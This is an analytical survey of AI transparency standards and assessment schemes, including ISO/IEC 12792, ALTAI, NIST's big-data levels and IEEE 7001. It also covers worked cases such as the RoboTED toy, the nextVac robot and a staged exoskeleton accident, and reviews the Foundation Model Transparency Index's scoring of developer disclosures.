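ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 12792, defines items of information that people may need about an AI system and explains how each is relevant to different stakeholders. The final draft, from May 2025, sorts these items into four levels, which refer to parts of a system and its surroundings. The levels are not ranked, and the standard has no grades. ISO and IEC published the first edition in November 2025, and it became a European standard that month as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

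| Level | Main categories in the final draft |
|---|---|
| Context | Societal context; environmental context |
| System | Basic information; organisational processes; applicability; overview of technical characteristics; access to internal elements; quality and performance |
| Model | Basic information; usage and interplay of models; technical characteristics; data used; functional correctness |
| Dataset | Basic information; provenance; properties; domain and purposes; biases and limitations; societal considerations; preparation; maintenance |

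The division is useful when several firms have contributed to a product. A bank that buys credit-scoring software built on another company's model could ask its supplier for the system-level items and have the supplier get the model-level and dataset-level items from the developer. The shared vocabulary would keep one firm from using "data provenance" to mean the name of a database while another uses it to mean a full account of who collected the data and how.

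The taxonomy can't be used to judge how good an answer is. One supplier might describe the provenance of its data in a sentence and another in forty pages, and both would have filled in the same heading. In the introduction to the final draft, ISO/IEC define transparency as the property "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". This is close to IEEE's definition, except that it doesn't require the information to be truthful.

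ISO/IEC also accept that the need for transparency varies with the system's context and the people involved, and the draft has a section on constraints on disclosure. They present the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards for a particular technology, industry or region. A banking standard might one day use the taxonomy's terms to list what every lender has to disclose. Until then, the bank has to decide what to disclose and how much detail each item needs.

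### Questions for self-assessment

AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a checklist for organisations to assess their own AI systems. The AI HLEG is an independent expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018. ALTAI covers seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The transparency requirement has 13 questions, counting sub-questions: six on traceability, five on communication with users and two on explainability.

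The two questions on explainability are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. According to a footnote, if the developers have no direct contact with users, the organisation should tell the developers about any misunderstandings. For example, a bank with an outside supplier would tell the supplier whenever staff misread a score.

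The survey question comes closer to measuring understanding than anything in the levels of IEEE 7001, most of which an assessor can check without speaking to a user. But the answer depends only on whether the survey takes place, so a bank could truthfully answer yes even if it found every quarter that nobody understood its model.

Both questions also refer only to "users". ALTAI elsewhere distinguishes users from "subjects", the people a system affects. At the bank, the loan officers are the more obvious users and the applicants are subjects. The bank could therefore answer yes to both questions after training its staff, even if it told applicants nothing. That would go against ALTAI's introduction to the questions, which states that people affected directly or indirectly should, as far as possible, get an explanation they can understand, so that they can contest the decision.

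A bank that filled in only the transparency section of ALTAI would miss some of the questions most relevant to applicants. Whether people know that a decision came from an algorithm is covered under the requirement on human agency, and whether independent third parties can audit the system is covered under accountability.

AI HLEG recommends that a mixed team complete the list, including, for example, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. The team's discussion may be more useful than its answers, since a procurement officer might learn from it that nobody has asked the supplier for logs. Organisations may leave out questions or add their own to suit their sector, which makes the list more useful internally but less useful for comparing organisations.

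ALTAI also has an online version. According to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, it produces a list of recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets the seven requirements, based entirely on the organisation's own answers. The experts do not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies with the requirements.

AI HLEG write that how much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. If nobody can explain why a model produced a particular result, they suggest that other measures may be required, including traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. This advice is sensible, but it gives no threshold. A bank could reasonably conclude either that a refused loan is serious enough to rule out an unexplainable model, or that good logs and an honest account of the error rate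 are sufficient.

### Levels for big data systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three transparency levels in NIST (2019), the security and privacy volume of a framework for systems that process very large amounts of data. A public working group with over 600 participants wrote the framework. Conformance is voluntary, and NIST states that the series does not represent its official positions.

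The levels describe the machinery a system has for explaining itself and keeping track of what it has told people:

1. At Level 1, the system explains its output online, usually in ordinary language that the intended users can understand. It does so through a "System Communicator", a portal where people can also review their own data and ask for its removal. The system keeps the explanations, with a record of what it disclosed.
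2. Level 2 adds a model of the particular field, such as lending, with its own roles and terms. The system must keep a full record of its transparency-related dealings with each user, in a way that protects privacy. It also needs a "System Learner Model", which teaches individual users what the system does, what the risks are and how it may share their data.
3. Level 3 adds formal, machine-readable descriptions of the field and of the learners. Automated reasoning then produces fully traceable explanations that depend on the person, the time and the feature in question. The system can also adjust its interface for children or people with impairments.

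A higher-level system has more features for recording and tailoring explanations, but the person receiving them does not necessarily get more information. A short letter from a small lender might give an applicant better reasons than a Level 3 system that security rules prevent from disclosing the decisive factor. Even at Level 1, there are records to check if an applicant and the bank disagree about what the bank disclosed.

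NIST's level numbers do not correspond to those of IEEE 7001. For users, IEEE's level 1 requires accessible information about how a system works in general, while NIST's level 1 requires an explanation of the system's actual output and a stored record of the disclosure. A supplier that claims "transparency level 1" should name the scheme.

The text is also hard to apply literally, because an assessor could defend reading Level 1 as either requiring or only recommending profiles of each user's interactions. It states that Level 1 "shall" achieve the necessary detail through these profiles, but the next sentence only recommends them, and they become mandatory at Level 2.

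NIST recognise that different people need different explanations of the same decision. For example, a prescription might need to be explained differently to the patient, the family, the pharmacist and a malpractice lawyer. They also suggest that developers may need empirical methods to measure how effective transparency is, but the three levels include no such test. Level 1 requires enough detail to meet the intended users' needs, and the organisation has to find out what those needs are. The description of the levels does not specify which level each type of system should reach.

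### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Intended audience | Form | Who fills it in | How much is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | A system, separately for five groups of people | Designers, including organisations that buy systems | Grade: levels 0 to 5 for each group | The designer or an assessor | The designer decides after an ethical risk assessment; formal compliance takes level 1 for one group |
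| VDE SPEC 90012 | A product, including its documents and how its developer made it | Consumers, companies and governments | Grade: a letter from A to G for each value | Left open; component makers can prove their own part | No minimum; buyers and governments may set one |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Items of information about the context, system, model and data | Any organisation involved with an AI system | Vocabulary | Whoever discloses the information | No threshold; needs vary with context and stakeholder |
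| ALTAI | A system and the organisation's practices around it | Organisations that develop, buy or use AI | Checklist | A mixed team, usually from the organisation itself | Depends on the context and the severity of errors |
| NIST big data levels | A system's functions for explaining and recording | Organisations that build or run big data systems | Grade: three cumulative levels | The organisation, voluntarily | Enough for the intended users; no level assigned to any type of system |

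The last column is the most disappointing for a deployer because no scheme has a rule that links a system's risk to a required grade or list, although some name the considerations that matter. This is partly deliberate, since a scheme that also set thresholds would have to cover every possible use in advance. The bank therefore has to decide for itself which grade or list to require.

### General and detailed schemes

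ALTAI's question about explaining decisions is general enough to fit almost any system, including a credit model, a diagnostic tool or a chatbot, but assessors must decide for themselves what counts as an explanation. For a credit model, one assessor might accept a page on the bank's website, while another might insist on reasons for each refusal.

Detailed questions are easier to check but fit fewer systems. Hauschke and Hildebrandt rate a model's documentation by having the assessor look for items such as the number of layers in the network and whether it calculates with 8, 16 or 32 bits. Anyone with the file can find these in minutes. However, a traditional credit scorecard has no layers, and a bank that rents access to a large language model may be unable to get the figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is even narrower, covering only companies that develop such models.

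Detail can also tie a scheme to a particular technique. NIST's Level 3 requires machine-readable descriptions of the field and automated reasoning, a natural choice in 2019. A language model can now adapt an explanation to a child or a specialist without either, but it would not meet Level 3. One good reason is that its explanations might not be traceable. It would also fail because it tailors them by a method the working group did not specify.

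More detail does not remove the need for judgement either. VDE's specification has twelve indicators for transparency, but assessors must still judge whether an interface "adequately informs" users and whether "relevant stakeholders" have access to the documents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, distinguish standards, which state requirements, from assessment procedures, which specify how to test whether a system meets them. They class IEEE 7001 as a standard, and their example procedures cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, but not transparency. For the bank's refusal letters, a procedure might specify how many letters to sample, which records to compare them with and how many errors to allow.

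Measures of transparency seem less developed than measures of fairness. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications on how to evaluate AI against the seven requirements that ALTAI uses. Earlier surveys of fairness offered the most developed measures, while surveys with developed criteria for the other requirements, including transparency, were lacking. McCormack and Bendechache found a need for standard criteria and significant barriers to agreeing on them.

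Having several assessors rate the same system separately would show how much the need for judgement matters. Hauschke and Hildebrandt explain how to combine letters but report no trial of whether different assessors choose the same ones. AI HLEG piloted an earlier version of its list with fifty in-depth interviews and two public questionnaires. The pilot collected opinions and suggestions, which can improve the wording of a question but can't show whether two teams would give the same answer about the same system.

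A deployer could run a small trial before relying on a scheme. The bank might have two people rate the same product independently and then compare their answers on each indicator. Comparing only the final grades would be misleading, because averages can hide disagreement. If one assessor gives two indicators an A and a G, and the other gives both a D, they disagree on both indicators but report the same final grade of D.

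The individual descriptions are also more useful in a contract than the overall grade. If the contract only requires "Transparency B", the supplier can make up for poor explanations with excellent data records. The bank can prevent this with a clause that requires the supplier to test its explanations with loan applicants and show the bank the results. It can take such clauses from VDE's observables, define their terms using ISO/IEC 12792, and set separate requirements for each group of people, as IEEE 7001 does.

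## Worked cases, fictional and real

Much of the public evidence on IEEE 7001 consists of worked cases, in which someone applies a scheme to a real or invented system. A case can show that the scheme is usable and that different systems get different results. Working through one can also make a designer write down reasons that others can dispute. But if the people who wrote the scheme also invented the system and the evidence, the case can't show that independent assessors would reach the same result. It also can't show that the chosen level of transparency is high enough, because nobody has had to rely on it after a refused loan or an accident.

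### RoboTED, a robot teddy bear

RoboTED is an imaginary smart teddy bear. It recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings, responds to hugs and shuffles across the floor. A chatbot on remote servers generates its conversation, and parents can use the bear to watch, listen to and speak to their child from elsewhere.

Alan Winfield and Katie Winkle assessed the toy's risks in their 2020 paper *RoboTed*, rating each one high, medium or low. They rated four as high:

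- The child may not know whether she is talking to the bear or to her parents.
- The parents may come to rely on the bear as a child minder.
- Hackers may get control of the cameras and motors.
- Without a data log, it may be impossible to investigate an accident.

The medium risks included obsessive play, a child's belief that the bear has feelings for her, theft of recordings, overheating batteries and people tripping over the toy. Winfield and Winkle recommended removing the child-minding function and adding a "RoboTED needs to sleep now" function to limit play and a secure logger that keeps the last few hours of data inside the toy.

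BS 8611, the British guide the assessors were following, did not list a missing log as a hazard. They added it themselves, along with weak security and several others. IEEE 7001's drafters refer designers to BS 8611 for help in choosing transparency levels, so a designer who worked through only the 20 hazards in the 2016 edition might never have asked whether the toy needed a log.

In their 2021 paper on the draft standard, Winfield and colleagues then assessed the same toy's transparency, assuming its makers had added the logger.

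| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents, which covers the risks of addiction, deception and too much trust; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys; descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
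| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logger |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can see |

Without the logger, the toy would have been at level 0 for investigators, so the scale does reflect a design change that matters. The table also shows a gap that the paper doesn't discuss. For the public, levels above 1 require warnings and information about the data a system collects, but RoboTED's claimed level is only 1. A visiting friend would be told that the bear is a robot without being told that its eyes are cameras.

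Level 2 for investigators suits some of the toy's hazards better than others. A log of sensor inputs, commands and motor movements would help explain why someone tripped over the bear. If something the bear said distressed a child, an investigator would want to know why the chatbot said it, but level 2 doesn't require a record of reasons. A log covering only a few hours would also reveal little about an addiction that developed over months.

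The evidence in an invented case can't turn out to be false. For investigators, the evidence is a statement that the toy has the required kind of logger. An assessor of a real toy would have to obtain a log and check that it was complete.

### nextVac, a hospital cleaning robot

To illustrate a specification, Winfield and colleagues invented nextVac, a respected maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits them, talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, and then writes down what transparency its new robot will need.

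| Group | Level required | What nextVac will provide | Reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A full manual; an interactive online guide for operators and facilities managers | The robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds indicate them, so it needs no complex interface |
| General public | 1, 2 | An obviously mechanical design; lights and sounds that show what it is doing; visible cues to its sensors; public information on the data it stores | None given |
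| Safety certifiers | 3 | Certification under a relevant safety standard; validation documents; a high-level simulation | None given |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A logger that records high-level decisions but no personal data | The robot has few behaviours and does not learn |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management; an ethical risk assessment; ethical governance; complete audit trails | None given |

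The case is most persuasive in the last column, though only two of the five groups have an entry there. Because nextVac gives its reasons, a hospital can argue with them. It could object, for example, that a warning light can indicate that the robot has stopped, but a nurse who finds it blocking a doorway may want to know why. If nextVac later installs software that learns, the reason given for investigators no longer holds, and the hospital has grounds to ask for level 4, which includes the reasons for the robot's decisions.

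Other parts of the specification are weaker. The highest level, for lawyers, largely describes what the company already had, including its quality certificate, governance processes and audit trails. Only the ethical risk assessment was still to come. For safety certification, the specification gives the example of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* says that ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots and lists hazards such as robot motion, wrong autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot. ISO 13482 seems a closer fit for a machine that shares a corridor with patients.

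The levels were also not based on an assessment of the robot's risks, which nextVac plans to carry out only after drafting a product specification. The paper stops before that stage, so it never shows a risk raising or lowering a level, which is the step a deployer most needs help with.

The case also ends before anyone builds the robot. The following continuation does not come from the paper. Suppose a hospital buys the robot and has an assessor check it on delivery. The logger records sensor inputs, commands, movements and high-level decisions, but in nextVac's own format. Level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard, so the robot reaches only level 2 for investigators. It meets the specification for every other group.

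The two documents show that the hospital asked for level 3 and received level 2. So after an accident, the hospital might need nextVac's software, and perhaps its staff, to read the log, even though nextVac could be at fault. The hospital could withhold part of the payment until nextVac converts the log or publishes its format.

The hospital could not work out what to ask for from the number alone. A logger that followed a standard but recorded no decisions would also be at level 2, and fixing it could mean changing the robot's control software. The assessor therefore has to record which part of level 3 is missing. A supplier could easily overlook the format, as in this illustration, because nextVac's entry for investigators mentions decisions but covers the format only by reference to the table of levels.

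### Medical diagnosis, credit scoring and content moderation

The scenarios in the appendices of IEEE 7001 extend the method to software. One concerns an AI system for medical diagnosis used by clinicians. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), the assessment requires levels 1 to 4 for clinicians. They must be able to learn interactively how the system works in general, and to ask it "why?" and "what if?" about its results.

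In the standard's credit-scoring scenario, the users are the loan applicants, who are affected by the decision, whereas in its medical scenario they are the professionals. Either choice is defensible, but it determines who gets the explanations. A hospital that followed the medical scenario could give its doctors good explanations and still have to decide separately what to tell patients.

A third scenario covers content moderation, in which an online platform decides which posts to remove or restrict. The user could be the person who wrote a post, the person who reported it or the employee who reviews the decision. Each needs different information, and the person whose post was removed most obviously needs to know why. A specification should therefore define "users" before setting a transparency level for them.

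### A scoresheet for explanations

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez thought IEEE 7001 covered explanations in too little detail, so they designed a one-page form to complement it. The form has no numbers or levels. The assessor mostly ticks boxes to produce a profile of the explanations a system can give. It distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local explanations, which concern a particular result.

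| Part of the scoresheet | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Whether the source code and training data are available, and whether there is access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field |
| Veracity | Whether the reliability of the explanations is low or high, and what the developers do to ensure it |
| Global explanations | Whether there is adequate information on how the system works and how well it works |
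| Features of local explanations | Whether they are interactive, can suit different people, and indicate the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises |
| Concepts | What the explanations refer to, such as examples, input features, beliefs, goals or preferences |
| Question types | Which questions the system can answer about the past, the future and hypothetical cases |
| Automation | Whether the system produces explanations itself, helps a person to produce them, or leaves all the work to a person |

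The question types are more specific than the "why?" and "what if?" of IEEE 7001. A refused applicant might ask "why not?", or why the bank refused this application but accepted a similar one. They might also ask "how to be?", meaning what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. Someone whose loan the bank has approved would find "how to still be?" more useful, meaning which changes, such as a fall in salary, would not reverse the decision.

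A separate checklist helps the assessor decide whether to tick the two boxes for global explanations. To tick "how well", for example, the assessor looks for information on the system's performance, its risks and when it should not be used. A loan model might be suitable only for salaried applicants.

The most important addition is veracity, meaning whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning. Explanations generated directly from the part of the system that makes the decision, or from a log of what it did, deserve a high rating. If developers instead build a second, simpler model to explain the first, they need to show that the two agree, for example by changing the supposed reason and checking that the decision changes too.

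In the medical scenario, Winikoff and colleagues found no entry on how the system derives its explanations or how a clinician could know that they are true. The scenario also doesn't cover whether an explanation indicates the system's confidence and the range of cases it applies to, or whether clinicians can ask what would have changed the recommendation. IEEE 7001's definition of transparency requires truthful information, but an assessor who works only from the scenario's list could tick "why?" without checking any of the answers.

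Winikoff and colleagues suggest a test that requires no access to the code. The assessor looks for two cases that have different outcomes, even though the explanation for the first mentions only features that the second also has. Suppose a diagnostic system recommends a biopsy for one patient and not for another, and explains the first recommendation solely by a shadow on the scan. If the second patient has the same shadow, the explanation has left out whatever made the difference. A bank could run the same test on pairs of loan applications.

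They applied the scoresheet to six systems.

| System | Explanations of particular results | Basis for relying on them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities in Wellington | Many types, produced automatically | No information on any steps to ensure that they are true |
| A generator of medical PET images | None, apart from a confidence level | Not applicable |
| A service robot that can fetch coffee | Many types, but the developers have to construct them by hand | A log kept by the robot's planner |
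| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Several types, produced automatically | Logs of what the system did |
| A team of agents that learn by trial and error | Three types, produced automatically | Derived from the part that controls the agents' behaviour |
| A taxi scheduler | By hand for the planner; none for the deep-learning part | Information recorded by the planner |

On the scoresheet, ChatGPT could answer a wider range of questions than Winikoff and colleagues had expected, but its reliability was a problem. The coffee robot's reasons were dependable, but only its developers could extract them. An assessor who checked only for the functions in IEEE's user levels would probably give ChatGPT levels 3 and 4 and the robot neither, even though the robot's reasons are more trustworthy.

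The published conversation with ChatGPT also shows how much an assessor has to interpret. When asked why it had recommended a wine region, ChatGPT listed the short drive, the scenery and the food. When asked why it hadn't recommended a particular gelato café, it praised the café and offered to include it, but never gave a reason for leaving it out. Assessors might disagree about whether that counts as an answer to "why not?"

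The team of learning agents raised a similar problem. Its developers had built it to answer questions such as "When do agents do this?", which the scoresheet doesn't list. Winikoff and colleagues classed this as a form of "how to be?", since the answer gives the conditions that lead to an action. The team's explanations describe what the agents are likely to do rather than what they did on a particular occasion. For the taxi scheduler, Winikoff and colleagues preferred a single sheet with notes on which answers applied to which part, because one overall answer would have been wrong for either the planner or the learned components.

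The scoresheet doesn't divide people into groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people moved between roles and took on viewpoints other than their own. They still tell assessors to identify the people concerned, their goals and the acceptable risk first, because whether a description is "adequate" depends on all three. The form has no space to record those choices. Two assessors could disagree about a box because one had a loan applicant in mind and the other a certifier, and the reason would not appear on their completed forms.

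These applications show that the form can handle very different systems, but they are weaker evidence that it is reliable. At least one of its three authors had helped to develop three of the six systems, and they acknowledge that nobody else had used the form. They had used it only to assess existing systems, so their suggestion that a bank could use it to specify the explanations for a future loan system remains untested.

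### An emotion recognition system

The cases so far rely heavily on what designers write about their systems. In a case from Austria, assessors also tested the system itself. The system was RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer in which a visitor stands in front of a film about a riot. A webcam captures the visitor's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues based on that classification.

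Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify the software with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a long questionnaire that covers six areas: transparency, fairness, reliability, protection of personal data, safety and security, and the balance between the system's autonomy and human control. The assessor describes the AI system, rates how much harm could arise in each area, and then examines the areas that need closer attention.

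Autischer and colleagues rated the need for transparency as low, reasoning that a lack of it would not much affect the installation's safety or usefulness, so they did not examine it further. They rated four other aspects as medium and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. The attempt failed, mainly because nobody had analysed possible bias.

The catalogue's rating stage partly answers how much transparency is enough, because it links the possible harm to the effort an assessor should make. But that link depends on whose interests count. Visitors might care a lot that a machine is reading their emotions, even if not knowing how it works does them no physical harm. European law is also stricter than the catalogue. Autischer and colleagues note in their later paper that the EU's AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and sets transparency requirements for such systems. A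 deployer who relied only on the catalogue's "low" rating could therefore miss a legal duty.

The first attempt relied almost entirely on documents, and the assessors had to fill some gaps with assumptions, including which model the installation used. They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with some nearly duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. The catalogue never directly addressed the code. The original developers had also moved on, so nobody could correct the problems the assessment revealed.

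For the second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the software so that they could test and improve it. The rebuilt model classified about 54% of the images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 27%. A model that spread its probability evenly across the four emotions would have a confidence of 25%. The rebuilt model's entropy, another measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model usually gave the emotions almost equal probabilities, which the accuracy figures in the documentation did not show.

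This is good evidence that testing can find things that documents omit. It is less certain that the original software had the same fault. The first paper reports 15,640 adjustable parameters for the original network, while the second reports about 1,700 for the rebuilt version. Autischer and colleagues accept that the two may behave differently in some cases.

They then enlarged the network, added training images and labelled the images by apparent gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, though on a partly different set of images, and confidence rose to 79%. Autischer and colleagues treat the increase in confidence as an improvement in reliability, which is only partly right. If both figures are averages over the same images, the model is now overconfident, and a visitor or operator who saw its confidence would trust it too much.

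The improved system passed on reliability and fairness, although its accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people and accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that anyone who used the system elsewhere would have to fix this first, but a care home told only that the system had passed would not learn about the gap.

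In this self-certification, the same people improved the system, judged which gaps were acceptable and awarded the pass. The case is therefore better evidence for the catalogue as a development tool than as a certification test, because answering its questions led to specific changes and produced documentation. It offers almost no evidence on the catalogue's transparency questions, which neither attempt worked through.

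### An employment service in Portugal

Portugal's national employment agency uses a system that rates unemployed people's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors see the rating and choose each person's support, such as retraining or help with a CV. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) uses this system to illustrate a method for designing explanations. The designer first identifies the people who need to understand the system, then their goals, then the questions they need answered, before choosing a technique.

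The agency's system had explanations for several groups. Counsellors saw the factors that had raised or lowered each person's rating, and officials received a bias audit of the whole system. The developers had not considered the unemployed people themselves. As Bell and colleagues point out, someone rated as low risk might want to challenge that rating, because a higher risk rating could bring better support.

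The case shows that starting with a list of people can reveal an omission that starting with a list of techniques would not. This success was easy, because Bell and colleagues applied their method in hindsight and the people affected by a decision are an obvious group to include. IEEE 7001 might not have ensured that the jobseekers were included. The counsellors are clearly users, but whether the jobseekers also count as users depends on which scenario the designer follows, the medical one or the credit one.

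Bell and colleagues also cite research finding that the explanations made counsellors more confident in their decisions but slightly lowered the quality of those decisions. Several of the schemes would reward this system for giving counsellors, one of its main groups, relevant reasons for each result. Only a study of how counsellors used those reasons could show that the explanations were not helping.

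### Staged accidents

A research group that includes Alan Winfield has tested event data recorders by staging accidents and having volunteers investigate them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged in February 2024 with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer move or lift things. This one, from the company Tribonix, supported the wearer's arms. Its recorder stored 12 values every second, including muscle signals, the commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

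In the story, a warehouse worker named Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes unsupervised. The exoskeleton then stops responding, and a box hits him in the face. The volunteers who played the witnesses improvised their lines, and all except the one playing Paul knew only their own part beforehand. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

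The investigators examined the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log. In the second accident, every recorded value had dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had planned to disconnect it. A broken data connection could conceivably leave a similar record, but Paul also said the device had stopped responding, which pointed to a loss of power.

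The scuffle was harder to explain. The log showed no arm movement from the exoskeleton at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing muscle signals, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail, as well as a safe response to power loss.

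Any scale that counts equipment can miss this kind of fault. An assessor who had examined the exoskeleton's design beforehand would have given it credit for a muscle-signal recorder, but the data were missing when the investigators needed them. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for a sample log from normal use and check now and then that the recorder still works.

Of the cases here, the staged accident comes closest to testing whether transparency information serves its purpose. The organisers knew the cause of Paul's accident and the investigators didn't, so the organisers could check whether the investigation had found the right answer. But it was a single event, with two investigators and a recorder that the organisers had helped to develop. Winfield and colleagues accept that such exercises are not strictly repeatable. No second team investigated without the log, so it is hard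 to tell how much the log added to the witnesses' accounts.

A deployer could easily adapt the method. For example, a bank could have one employee introduce an error, such as a wrong income figure, into a test copy of its credit system so that the system refuses an application. A colleague who doesn't know about the error would then try to find the cause from the log and the refusal letter. If several colleagues fail, the records are inadequate for that kind of error, whatever level the system has reached.

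### Use by outsiders

People outside the IEEE 7001 working group do not appear to have published any assessment of a deployed system against the standard. Companies may have done such assessments privately, but other buyers cannot learn from them. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what communities want from robots that support wellbeing, notes that auditing services and frameworks for robots are still limited compared with those for other AI systems. It lists IEEE 7001 among the emerging standards.

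The closest real counterpart to nextVac is the hospital disinfection robot that McGinn and colleagues assessed with BS 8611. But Winfield co-authored that study, and an ethical risk assessment is only one input to a set of transparency levels.

A useful first case would involve a system already in use and at least two assessors who worked separately and had no part in writing the standard. They would publish the evidence for each level and any disagreements, then return after a complaint or accident to check whether the information had been sufficient. For now, a buyer who receives a 7001 assessment from a supplier has no independent example to compare it with, and should ask to see the manual, the sample log and the other evidence behind each level.

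## Audits of what model developers publish

Outside researchers have scored thousands of model descriptions, the general disclosures of large AI companies, and the training data summaries that EU law now requires. A bank choosing a model may well come across these scores because they cover well-known firms.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 pages of documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to a summary in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), only 44.2% of models had a model card, and the documentation often departed from established guidelines on structure and content. Hugging Face has also tried assessing cards by their section titles, which quickly finds missing headings but can't distinguish a careful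 paragraph on limitations from a vague one.

Many large companies now publish model cards, technical reports or system cards, which describe a model together with the safeguards around it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that these documents generally left out essential facts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

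A later system card can contain less detail on a topic than an earlier one. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less on enforcement in the card for o3, a later model.

### The 100 questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score developers on all such disclosures together. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT run it through Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They score each company on its flagship model, which the company chooses based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society.

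The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators in three domains. The researchers used the same 100 in 2023 and 2024 and revised them heavily for 2025.

| Domain | What it covers | Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Indicators in 2025 | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, labour, computing power and cost | 32 | 34 | What are the five largest sources of licensed data? |
| Model | The model's properties, capabilities, risks and release | 33 | 30 | Can outsiders reproduce the developer's risk tests from published code and prompts? |
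| Downstream | Use of the model, policies, monitoring and accountability | 35 | 36 | How often does the developer enforce its acceptable use policy? |

Each indicator is worth one point, so a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Notes with each indicator describe what counts as a sufficient answer, and in 2025 the team also gave companies an example answer for each one.

### How developers influence their scores

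In 2023, the team searched the internet for each company's public information. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently, discussed disagreements and gave each company two weeks to contest the result.

Searching in this way can miss information. Nathan Lambert and three co-authors criticized the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), published by EleutherAI, an open-source research group. They complained that the team had marked the model BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although a paper linked from its documentation gave this information. They rescored the model at 85%. They had a stake in the result, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

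From 2024, the team asked companies to write their own reports answering each question. Companies could also publish new information in the process, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, calculate that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have risen from 37 the year before to about 44, rather than to 58.

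The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index team wrote reports for six companies that had not written their own: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

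Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54. The gap is partly because only the company knows some of the answers, such as how it organises its staff. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Those companies may also be more open in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

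In 2025, all 13 companies could respond to their initial scores, and the responses raised the average by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore partly measures how much work it put into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of decisions in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. This is good evidence of reliability, though chance accounts for some of the agreement. First-round scores in 2025 averaged about 31, and two people who each said yes at random to 31% of the questions would agree 57% of the time. The scorers belonged to the team that runs the index, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would apply the rules the same way. Stanford's centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, but Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the scores.

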